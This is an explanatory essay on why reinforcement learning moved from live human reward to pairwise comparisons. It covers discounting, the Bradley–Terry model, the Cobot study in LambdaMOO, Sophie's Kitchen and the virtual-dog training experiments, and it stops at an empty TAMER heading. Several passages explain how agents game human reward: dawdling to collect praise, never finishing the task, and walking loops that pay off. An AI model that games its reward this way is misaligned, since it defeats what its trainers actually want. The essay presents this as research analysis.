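# Why deep reinforcement learning moved from real-time human reward to pairwise comparisons

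## Two ways for a person to tell an agent what is good

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, although most people would recognise a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. When there is no such rule, a person can judge what the agent does instead.

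People have supplied those judgments in two main ways. In the 2000s, a person typically watched the agent act and rewarded or punished it in real time. From 2017, researchers training deep neural networks mostly showed people two recorded behaviours and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on those predictions. Developers of chat assistants later adopted this method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

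The usual explanation for the change is that people score inconsistently and with bias, and that scoring takes too much of their time. Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that an agent that takes its rewards straight from a person has to wait for them. Earlier, Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, described a bias among trainers toward giving more positive reward than negative. These complaints are all plausible, but they concern different problems, and comparisons address only some of them.

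### Agents, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent is in some state (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speed) and takes an action, such as a push at the knee. Its policy is the rule that fixes an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. After the action comes a new state and a reward. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards usually count for less:

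return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets no reward for two steps and a reward of 10 on the third. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. With γ = 0, it is zero, and the first two steps look worthless. Knox and Stone call an agent with γ = 0 fully myopic.

Discounting matters here because a person's "good" differs in meaning from a programmed reward. A programmed reward scores what just happened, such as the metres walked, and the agent has to add up the scores that follow a step to find out whether the step was wise. A trainer who presses the "good" button has often already considered those consequences, and means that the step was the right one to take. Adding up these judgments over a long future can therefore count the same consequences twice. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects with human trainers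 had all discounted more steeply than is normal. Researchers rarely set the discount factor, γ, below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward. With human trainers they had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and TAMER, Knox and Stone's own system for learning to predict a trainer's signals, used 0.

### Interactive shaping and the reward model

In interactive shaping, a person, the trainer, watches an agent act and trains it by sending positive or negative signals as it goes. The word "shaping" comes from B. F. Skinner's work on animals, in which the experimenter reinforces closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) formalised the problem. The agent receives a sequence of states and can act in each. From time to time, a trainer who understands what good performance is also sends it a positive or negative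 number reflecting the trainer's opinion of what it has just done. The agent has to find the best policy it can from these inputs alone.

With this kind of feedback, called scalar reward, a person rates one behaviour on its own, either with a number or with a "good" or "bad" that is coded as a number. The simpler of the two ways to use it is to put each signal in place of the programmed reward, so that a button press is the reward for that moment. Learning then depends on the trainer staying to give feedback.

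The alternative is to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the feedback a person would give a piece of behaviour. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the function until its predictions match the feedback collected so far. The model can then supply rewards for millions of steps that no person watches. Its predictions may be wrong, especially for behaviour unlike anything the person judged.

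### A rater whose standard moves

For example, a rater might score three clips of a robot learning to walk, each from 0 to 10. The robot shuffles in clip A, limps in B and walks evenly in C. By the rater's initial standard, the clips deserve 5, 6 and 7. The rater scores A and B. Halfway through the session, after seeing the robot do better, the rater becomes stricter by 2 points, then scores C and sees A again.

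| Clip | By the opening standard | By the stricter standard | Scores the rater enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shuffles) | 5 | 3 | 5, later 3 |
| B (limps) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C (walks evenly) | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The scores contradict each other, even though the rater made no careless mistake. Clip A received both a 5 and a 3. Worse, B scored higher than C, although at any moment of the session the rater would score C one point above B. A reward model fitted to these scores by least squares would assign 4 to A, 6 to B and 5 to C, and an agent trained on it would learn to limp.

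This kind of drift is a realistic worry, though the early evidence for it was thin. Knox and Stone thought it likely that trainers expect more for the same reward as the agent's policy improves, but said they had not tested the idea. If they were right, the drift would be especially harmful, because the agent's better behaviour comes later in training and would be judged by a harsher standard.

Now show the rater B and C together and ask only which is better. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rater's underlying opinion of the two clips and b for whatever the mood or strictness of the moment adds to both. The comparison depends on

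(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂

and b has gone. With C first, the difference is 7 − 6 = 1 before the change of standard and 5 − 4 = 1 after it. The same subtraction disposes of a rater who is generous to everything, so a positive bias cancels too, provided it lifts good and bad behaviour alike. It also lets an engineer pool answers from a strict rater and a lenient one.

The argument is much older than deep learning, and people who mark school examinations know it well. According to a research summary from Cambridge Assessment, an examinations organisation, the psychometrician David Andrich pointed out in 1978 that judges' personal standards "cancel out" in paired comparison. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, say the same of severe and lenient markers, provided that the judges can perceive differences in quality by a shared set of criteria.

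Subtraction removes only what is common to both clips. If a rater who used to care about speed starts to care about posture, the two clips' scores change by different amounts and the preference can flip. The algebra also doesn't show that people are good at comparing. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, examined the claim that humans judge better by comparison than in absolute terms, and wrote that the technique was spreading into high-stakes testing despite relatively little research on it.

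### From choices back to numbers

An agent still needs a numerical reward, and "C is better than B" is not a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

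If one point on the rater's scale equals one unit of hidden score, clip C leads clip B by 1, and the probability that the rater picks C is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. C leads clip A by 2, which gives 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one beats the other. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to its steps.

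Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose raters choose C over B 73 times in 100. The algorithm tries different score differences and penalises each one by the average of −log P over the raters' answers. The penalty is 0.69 for a difference of 0, 0.58 for a difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2, so the fit settles close to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

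We can estimate the size of the gap between B and C only because 27 answers went the other way. If raters never disagreed with one another or with themselves, we could tell that C beats B but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that, under this kind of model, noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, while noisy ones also reveal their relative size.

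Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think that how often people prefer one response to another is a poor measure of how much better it is. They give the example of two corrections to a chatbot's answers, one removing an obvious spelling mistake and the other removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the formula assigns both corrections the same value. They add that real datasets usually hold only one comparison for any given pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but more data would not answer their first objection, because people can agree on which option is better whether the difference matters a little or a lot.

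### What a comparison leaves out

Because the formula contains only differences, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of its predictions. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. This can do harm in some tasks, but not when every attempt lasts the same number of steps, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change which policy is best. It also does no harm when a chatbot gets one reward for each whole response, since the constant is added only once per response.

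Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long an attempt lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid world in which the agent gets −1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If the direct route takes 5 steps and a detour takes 20, the returns are −5 and −20, so the agent should go straight to the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, each step gives +1 and the returns become +5 and +20, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both reward functions equally well.

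Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so practitioners have to set it by other means. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and removed episodes of variable length from their tasks. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness is part of the reason practitioners commonly force every task to a fixed length. In interactive shaping, an agent can collect praise by dawdling, a known hazard that comes from where zero lies. Comparisons discard the trainer's zero, biased or not, but the engineer must then choose another, so the claim that comparisons cure positive bias needs qualifying.

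A comparison also doesn't show whether both options are bad. On a scale from 0 to 10, two clips that deserve 1 and 2 produce the same preference, with the same probability of 0.73, as two that deserve 8 and 9. If the robot falls over in both clips, the record still shows a winner, whereas scores on the scale would show that both were bad. Some datasets add an option for such cases. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments on language-model responses, include "Neither response is valid" for pairs too poor to make choosing a winner worthwhile. This answer is an absolute judgment added to a comparative task, and the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent it.

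Each comparison also carries less information than a score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) note in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that a rating between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit. They do not conclude that scores are better, because most of the variation in a rater's scores may be noise. Which method works better depends on how noisy each is in practice, which has to be measured.

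### Three changes that often go together

The move from live reward to comparisons combines three steps, which accounts of it tend to treat as one. An engineer can take any of the three without the others, though some combinations are awkward.

Learning a reward model, instead of feeding the person's signals straight to the agent, does the most to reduce the human time needed, because the agent can then practise for far longer than anyone would be willing to watch. The model doesn't have to be learned from comparisons, since TAMER fitted one to live positive and negative signals in 2009. Kaufmann and colleagues record that the first work on learning from comparisons used them to train policies directly, without a reward model.

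Having people judge recorded clips instead of live action mainly addresses a timing problem. A live trainer reacts late, and a fast agent has taken several more actions by the time the signal arrives, so the software has to guess which actions the signal was about. This is called the credit assignment problem. A judgment on a clip applies to that clip, although it still does not show which moment within it was good. Recording also means that the agent need not wait for an answer and that several people can judge the same behaviour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that, for a simulated robot with many joints, it is hard to tell whether one particular action in one particular state is good, whereas a stretch of movement shows its outcome. A rater can either score such a stretch or compare it with another.

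Comparing behaviours instead of scoring them removes the offset b, but it also loses the zero point. The offset cancels only if the rater judges both behaviours by the same standard. The easiest way to arrange that is to play two clips side by side, so in practice comparison relies on recording. In all seven tasks that Shah and colleagues gave to online workers, the median time was shorter for comparing than for scoring, but each comparison gives less information than a score, so a reward model may need more of them.

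The 2017 experiment that brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning also used a reward model and recorded clips. Its success on tasks far harder than the older systems had attempted is therefore weak evidence that any one of the three was responsible. To show that comparisons in particular helped, an experimenter has to keep the reward model and the clips and change only what the rater is asked.

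## Cobot, a chat agent rewarded and punished by its users

Cobot was a program that ran as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. Users moved between rooms that other users had written, talked to whoever was there, and acted things out by typing commands called verbs. Typing "comfort buster", for example, told everyone in the room that you were comforting Buster. From September 1999 Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people. It answered questions about who talked to whom and held rough conversations, but it rarely spoke first.

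On 10 May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs released a version of Cobot that spoke unprompted and that users could train. They analysed its logs through 10 October. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, call it perhaps the first successful application of reinforcement learning in such a complex online social environment. It is also an early record of training an agent with rewards from people who are free to ignore it.

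### How users trained the agent

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, one of which was to stay silent. Four actions started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two others started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which somebody announces, say, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot made its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in recent conversation. It could also remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet") or introduce two users it had never seen interact.

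The researchers thought it impossible to write rules for when each of these actions would be welcome, so they left that to the users. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. LambdaMOO users already had verbs such as "hug" and "spank" for showing approval and disapproval, often as a joke, and many had been using them on Cobot for months. The researchers therefore counted these verbs as feedback too, with a smaller weight.

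Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that any feedback arriving before the next action was credited to the latest one. Actions came minutes apart, so a slow reaction did little harm. But Cobot also replied to people who spoke to it, and those replies were not part of the learning. If someone hugged it for a witty answer, the reward was credited to its latest action, such as a roll call, instead of the answer.

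Cobot learned a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone, and acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present. Each policy could depend on circumstances such as how much the user was talking, how many of the user's usual companions were in the room and whether there had been a roll call recently.

### Few signals, mostly from a few people

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and only 3,171, about 5%, drew any feedback. The researchers could not get more data by having Cobot act more often, because LambdaMOO users had little patience with programs that filled the room with text. Before the release, the researchers had tested the software in a private room, partly to decide how often it should speak.

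The 254 users who gave feedback did so about a dozen times each on average, but few were close to that average. 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of all those that drew a response.

For the great majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform, with each of the nine actions about equally likely. Isbell and colleagues think most people had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and may not have had a consistent one.

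### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward went down over time, whereas a rising average is the usual sign that an agent is learning when a program supplies the reward. The published curve is a running average, the total reward so far divided by the number of actions so far, so it falls whenever recent actions earn less than earlier ones.

People were giving Cobot less feedback of any kind. To check whether they had tired of it and begun to punish it, the researchers drew a second curve that counted punishments and rewards equally. This curve would have stayed level if users had simply switched from rewarding to punishing, but it fell too.

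Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons, one of which is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO users prized novelty, and a feature that delighted them when new could later irritate them. The researchers had seen this happen with other objects in LambdaMOO, but they admit that it was hard to quantify, and they report no measurement of it for Cobot's nine actions.

Their other reason is that satisfied users stop responding. Once Cobot seemed to be behaving as they wished, people saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. This can lower the average reward even as the agent improves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user likes only one of the nine actions. In its first 900 actions, the agent picks that one 100 times, and the user rewards it 50 times. In the next 900, the agent has learned to pick it 800 times, but the user rewards it only 20 times. The share of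 welcome actions has risen from 11% to 89%, while the reward per action has fallen from 0.056 to 0.022.

User M is the main evidence that something like this happened. M liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. A uniform policy would have chosen them with probability 0.22, since they were two of the nine actions. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices, and it ranges from 0 for a policy that always does the same thing to 2.2 for a uniform policy over nine actions. The reported entropy of M's policy was 0.03, so nearly all of the probability must have gone to one of the two kinds of roll call. Cobot's actual behaviour also shifted strongly toward roll calls whenever M was in the room. Yet M gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. So did User S, whose policy chose remarks about the state of the room with probability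 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a uniform policy.

These two cases show that an agent can closely fit a person's expressed preferences while the person gives it less reward over time. It is less certain that M gave less reward out of satisfaction. The comparison between M's rewards and the policy uses M's average reward for each action, so it cannot show whether M still enjoyed roll calls in October. A user who had tired of roll calls and stopped paying attention, or who visited the Living Room less often, would leave a similar record.

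The study had no control group, which could have helped to separate these explanations. If feedback had declined just as fast for a second Cobot that accepted the same rewards but kept choosing at random, satisfaction could not have been the main cause. The study also covers a single community, whose users the researchers describe as generally curious and technically savvy, and they regarded replication as "virtually impossible". *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), their first account, calls the results "preliminary but compelling", which seems fair. Human feedback does not always decline, since feedback rates rose during training in a later experiment, Sophie's Kitchen.

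### What no feedback means

Users gave no feedback on about 95% of Cobot's actions. Their silence could mean that they approved, were bored, hadn't noticed, or had no opinion. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, which is worse than praise and better than punishment. If a user stops praising an action because they have come to take it for granted, the algorithm therefore lowers its estimate of that action's value.

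Later, in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argued that the meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the trainer's habits. In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action was right, sometimes wrongly, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten, and responds to 90% of the actions that seem right but only 10% of those that seem wrong. Silence then follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, so it is good evidence that the action was wrong. If the trainer's two response rates are swapped, so are these figures, and silence is good evidence that the action was right.

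When Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual agent online, the trainers differed in which actions they responded to. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded right actions and gave no feedback on wrong ones. In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 mainly to wrong actions, and in 3 to neither. On those figures, an agent that had to guess what silence meant would do best to treat it as criticism.

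*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, including Isbell (2015), reports evidence to the contrary. In the experiment, 26 volunteers judged the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the agent learned better when the algorithm counted their silence as approval. This held even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The researchers caution that the recorded play was better than random, so a rule that approved of everything in it would have helped anyway.

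User M's case is harder than either experiment because M's habits changed as Cobot improved. M responded often early on, when silence may have meant indifference, but later silence may have meant that everything was fine. Loftin and colleagues recognise that trainers may change strategy in response to the agent's behaviour, but an algorithm would have to detect the change from the feedback alone, as that feedback became scarcer.

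The simplest way to avoid having to interpret silence is to require an answer about each piece of behaviour before the person moves on to the next. Pairwise comparison does this, but so does asking for a score out of ten. The silence of Cobot's users is therefore a reason to ask people for feedback rather than wait for them to volunteer it, but it doesn't help in choosing between comparisons and scores. The same problem arises wherever feedback is voluntary, as when chatbot users rate answers.

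### A reward that moves

Pairwise comparisons cannot cancel out the changes of taste that Isbell and colleagues describe. Someone who preferred a roll call to an introduction in May might have tired of roll calls by September and genuinely prefer the introduction, and a reward model fitted to both answers would average two different tastes. Correcting for this would require continually collecting new judgments and giving less weight to old ones, which is difficult with fewer than 700 feedback events a month.

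Some apparent drift may be a stable preference that depends on something the agent doesn't track. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this because the researchers gave its policies the recent history of roll calls. Without that information, User O's feedback on roll calls would have seemed to change from day to day.

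### Limiting the influence of enthusiasts

The researchers used separate policies for users partly because they expected a few users to supply a disproportionate share of the training. Under a single policy for the whole community, User M's taste for roll calls would have shaped Cobot's behaviour even when M was away. Instead, M's preferences affected Cobot only when M was present, and Cobot went back to a more even mixture of actions when M left.

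The mixing rule also had to allow for the same number meaning different things from different users. User M's feedback averaged about 1.0 units per event and User S's about 1.5, partly because a user could reward the same action several times, and nothing suggests that S cared 50% more. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* sets out the method behind Cobot's mixture. It gives each person present the same total number of votes over what the agent does, so someone who doubles every reward gains no extra control. The algorithm then chooses each person's votes to get that person the best result given everyone else's votes, so nobody should gain by misreporting their preferences.

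A plain average of policies, which is simpler than Shelton's rule, shows how User M's influence shrinks as the room fills up. If M is in the room with one user who has no preference, the chance of a roll call is about 0.6, halfway between 0.99 and 0.22. With four such users, it drops to 0.38. M still has some influence because the others' near-uniform policies don't strongly favor any other action. Most of Cobot's users had policies like that. The rule gave them equal weight, but they had given Cobot too little feedback for it to learn what they preferred.

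Isbell and colleagues expected separate policies to speed up learning, since no policy had to represent which of some 250 people were present. But each policy learned from only one user's feedback, so a newcomer who shared M's tastes would have had to teach Cobot about roll calls from the beginning.

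## Sophie's Kitchen: people use reward to encourage and to guide

Isbell and colleagues had to infer from logs what Cobot's users meant by a reward. For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal brought 18 people into a laboratory, recorded every reward they gave, and interviewed them afterwards. Earlier projects had mostly fed human reward to algorithms built for programmed reward, assuming the two were interchangeable, and the study tested that assumption.

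### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

The participants played a video game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To succeed, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, counting every combination of positions and contents. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a programmed reward of −1.

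Players dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, at any time without pausing the game. They could also click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, which the researchers recorded only to find out what players were trying to communicate. The instructions described both kinds of reward as feedback and stated that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

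Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After each action it updates the estimate using the reward r and the best estimate available in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, which sets how far each estimate moves, was 0.3. The discount factor γ was 0.75. Sophie chose at random among the actions with the highest estimates.

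All but one of the players taught Sophie the task, so the mismatches described below didn't make learning impossible, though they may have slowed it. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, players' strategies greatly influenced how long learning took.

### Rewards for actions that had not happened yet

Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken, but many players had the next action in mind. For eight of them, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to objects were for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 players also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced it. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with these objects, so the praise made sense only as a hint to pick them up. Many players said in interviews that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should use next.

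These anticipatory rewards can go wrong. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, and Sophie, holding the spoon at the shelf, puts it down. The player wants Sophie to take the bowl next, so the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1. The algorithm raises its estimate for putting down the spoon to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and leaves its estimate for picking up the bowl at zero. If Sophie then picks up the spoon again, it returns to the state where putting down the spoon is rated 0.3, so the estimate for picking up the spoon rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. The algorithm now rates picking up the spoon above picking up the bowl, because of a reward that the player meant for the bowl.

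The design may have exaggerated the habit, since clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. The count also doesn't cover ordinary rewards, which had no object attached. But the habit also appeared outside this game. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, which describes using TAMER on a physical robot, mentions the same tendency in informal tests and compares it to an adult calling out when a child is walking towards a dangerous street.

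### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that players gave more praise because Sophie improved.

Q-learning treats a player's encouragement as ordinary reward. Suppose a player sends 0.3 for every harmless step and the maximum of 1 when the cake is done, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.75, finishing at once is worth 1, while taking harmless steps forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.75), or 1.2, so the agent does better by never finishing.

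The researchers suggested that players may have thought Sophie needed encouragement, or felt bad about punishing it. They also suggested that players may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. A player who praises the few right actions and ignores the wrong ones would also give mostly positive rewards, without overrating anything. The published percentages don't show which actions received the rewards, so we can't tell from them whether players did this or praised mistakes.

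### Feedback that increased with progress

The researchers expected Sophie's players to give less feedback over time, because Cobot's users had. Instead, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Unlike Cobot's users, they had also come to a laboratory to train an agent, and their pay depended on how well it baked.

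Q-learning assumes that the rule behind the rewards stays the same. If players respond more often as they gain confidence, the same correct action may receive nothing early on and praise later. This timing is also unhelpful because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. However, players did drop a habit when they could see that it failed. Many tried object rewards at first but stopped when they noticed that these had no special effect.

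### Separate channels for separate messages

Thomaz and colleagues proposed giving people other ways to communicate what they had been trying to express with reward. In a later version of the game, players could right-click an object to suggest it, and Sophie would try to choose an action involving that object. Thomaz (2006) reports in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that Sophie learned in fewer actions and with fewer failed attempts with this guidance. When Sophie also looked at the objects it was choosing between, players gave more guidance at uncertain moments and less at others.

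Another version added an "undo" response. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. Thomaz compared this version with the original, using 97 online players:

| Average per training session | Original | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

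The drops in failures and in actions before the first success were statistically significant, but the drop in total actions was not. These results don't show that players had wanted a reversal when they punished Sophie, because an agent that backs out of bad situations might fail less often whatever people mean by punishment. They also don't test whether players had stopped punishing because Sophie seemed to ignore them, which would require knowing whether punishment became more common once Sophie responded to it.

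Some evidence supports the idea that players were trying to encourage Sophie. MacQuarrie (2012), in a student summary of a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when players could direct a message at the robot. If so, at least some of the extra praise was not feedback on Sophie's last action.

### Reward as a message

Even with extra buttons, the agent still treats the main reward signal as something to maximise. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that this is the underlying mistake, and that a learner should instead treat a person's reward as information about which actions are worthwhile. A child who takes a parent's praise as a sign that sharing toys is worthwhile can keep sharing when the parent is away, whereas a child who shares only to earn the praise has no reason to.

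The two accounts make different predictions when a learner can return to where it started. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), used a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should go up two tiles and then right two tiles into a house, keeping off the four garden tiles. It can also go up two tiles and right one, then back down through the garden to the start. If a trainer gives 0.5 for each of the four steps that follow the path or leave the garden, and −0.5 for each of the other two, the dog gains 1 per lap, so a dog that maximises reward will keep walking laps.

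In one experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Their feedback for this lap added up to 1.20 on average. The researchers also asked which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback. Going by those answers, 36 of the 39 people had given feedback that made at least one loop worth repeating for a dog.

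Perhaps these people wanted to reinforce good behaviour and didn't notice the loops. To test whether trainers would correct the problem once they saw it, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that actually learned. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about what the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but trainers were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. Trainers whose dogs exploited the loops did not cut their rewards for intermediate steps any more than other trainers did. Reward-maximising dogs were capable of learning the task, since simulated trainers with a better reward scheme could teach it to them. Treating reward as evidence also worked better in two further experiments, one with dogs that never acted at random and one with a virtual child.

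This is strong evidence that the feedback people naturally give is the wrong input for an agent that maximises long-run reward. It is weaker evidence about what they intend, because someone who meant to reinforce, but could not work out from ten short training days why the dog kept turning back, would behave in much the same way.

A low discount factor removes the incentive to loop. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on some of the same experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) note that the two kinds of learner behave the same if the reward-maximiser gives little weight to future reward. That helps to explain why earlier projects with human trainers discounted so steeply. But a low discount factor doesn't work with every trainer. In the single-step experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house. From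 them, an agent that considered only the immediate reward would learn to stay on the path but little about which way to go.

The same research found no significant positive or negative bias in the single-step experiment, where people had to respond to every action before they could continue. Their average response was −0.03. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result fits the more mundane explanation of Sophie's rewards, that people who are allowed to stay silent often do so instead of punishing.

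It also offers firmer evidence of drift than Knox and Stone had. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog whose behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. Rewards for the same correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 per day, and by the twelfth day averaged about 0.43. Trainers may have been raising their standards or deliberately phasing out rewards. Either way, an algorithm that treated each reward as a measure of the step's value would rate those steps lower over time. The later algorithm COACH is based on the idea that feedback depends on what the learner already does.

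### Treating feedback as categories

In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues object to coding feedback as numbers. An engineer might code a trainer's "ok" and "good" as 1 and 3, or as 1 and 17, and nothing in the trainer's behaviour shows which is right. Coding silence as zero is no better, because it doesn't show the agent whether to change what it is doing. The researchers propose treating praise, punishment and silence as three categories of evidence whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. The model of silence in their 2015 paper is based on this idea.

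Those habits depend on who is training. In that paper's 227 sessions, silence was on balance a sign of disapproval, but the sessions came from studies that had sought out dog trainers, many of whom avoid punishment on principle. Loftin and colleagues then recruited 211 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and offered a bonus for a well-trained agent. In about 86% of the sessions they analysed, the trainer usually responded to both right and wrong actions. An interpretation of silence that suits one group of trainers can therefore be wrong for another.

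The researchers also varied what the agent looked like. They found no significant difference in how often people used each training strategy with a dog and with a robot. This is weak evidence against the idea that people go easy on agents because they feel sorry for them, although people may feel sorry for a robot too.

With categories, trainers don't have to choose numbers, but they can still make mistakes. An estimated 8.5% of the explicit responses in the first two studies were mistakes, such as a reward for a wrong action. Some trainers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded at the wrong time. A category also doesn't show whether the trainer was praising the last action or the next one.

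### What happens to these problems in a comparison

A comparison is a categorical judgment, with no missing feedback to interpret. Because the clips are recorded, raters also can't give reward early to steer Sophie's next action, though asking for a score for each clip would prevent this equally well. Raters still want to guide her but have no way to do so. If Sophie ignores the bowl in both clips, choosing the better clip does nothing to point it out. A rater might also prefer the clip that ends with Sophie facing the bowl, because of what seems likely to happen next. The reward model would then credit the steps inside the clip for something that happens after it.

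Encouragement cancels only if the rater would add the same amount to both clips. Someone who wants to encourage effort may choose a clumsy attempt at something new over a competent repetition of something old, and this choice looks the same as a judgment of quality. In Sophie's Kitchen, the researchers could at least see the surplus of praise and ask about it. Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so no such surplus can appear.

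The falling rewards for the virtual dog are less of a problem with comparisons. Rewards for the intermediate steps fell at about the same rate, so the differences between them would have changed little. Even if the gap between a right step and a wrong one narrowed, a trainer comparing the two would still choose the right one.

The loops can remain with comparisons, because the agent still maximises a sum of rewards. Suppose the dog's trainer compares one-step clips and always chooses a correct step over a wrong one. A reward model fitted to those answers could give 0.5 to each correct step and −0.5 to each wrong one. The lap through the garden, with four correct steps and two wrong ones, would again earn 1. The trainer can reject the loop only if the clips are long enough to show it. With six-step clips, the trainer could compare a whole lap with a walk into the house, and choose the house.

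## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer, and the limits of a trainer's attention

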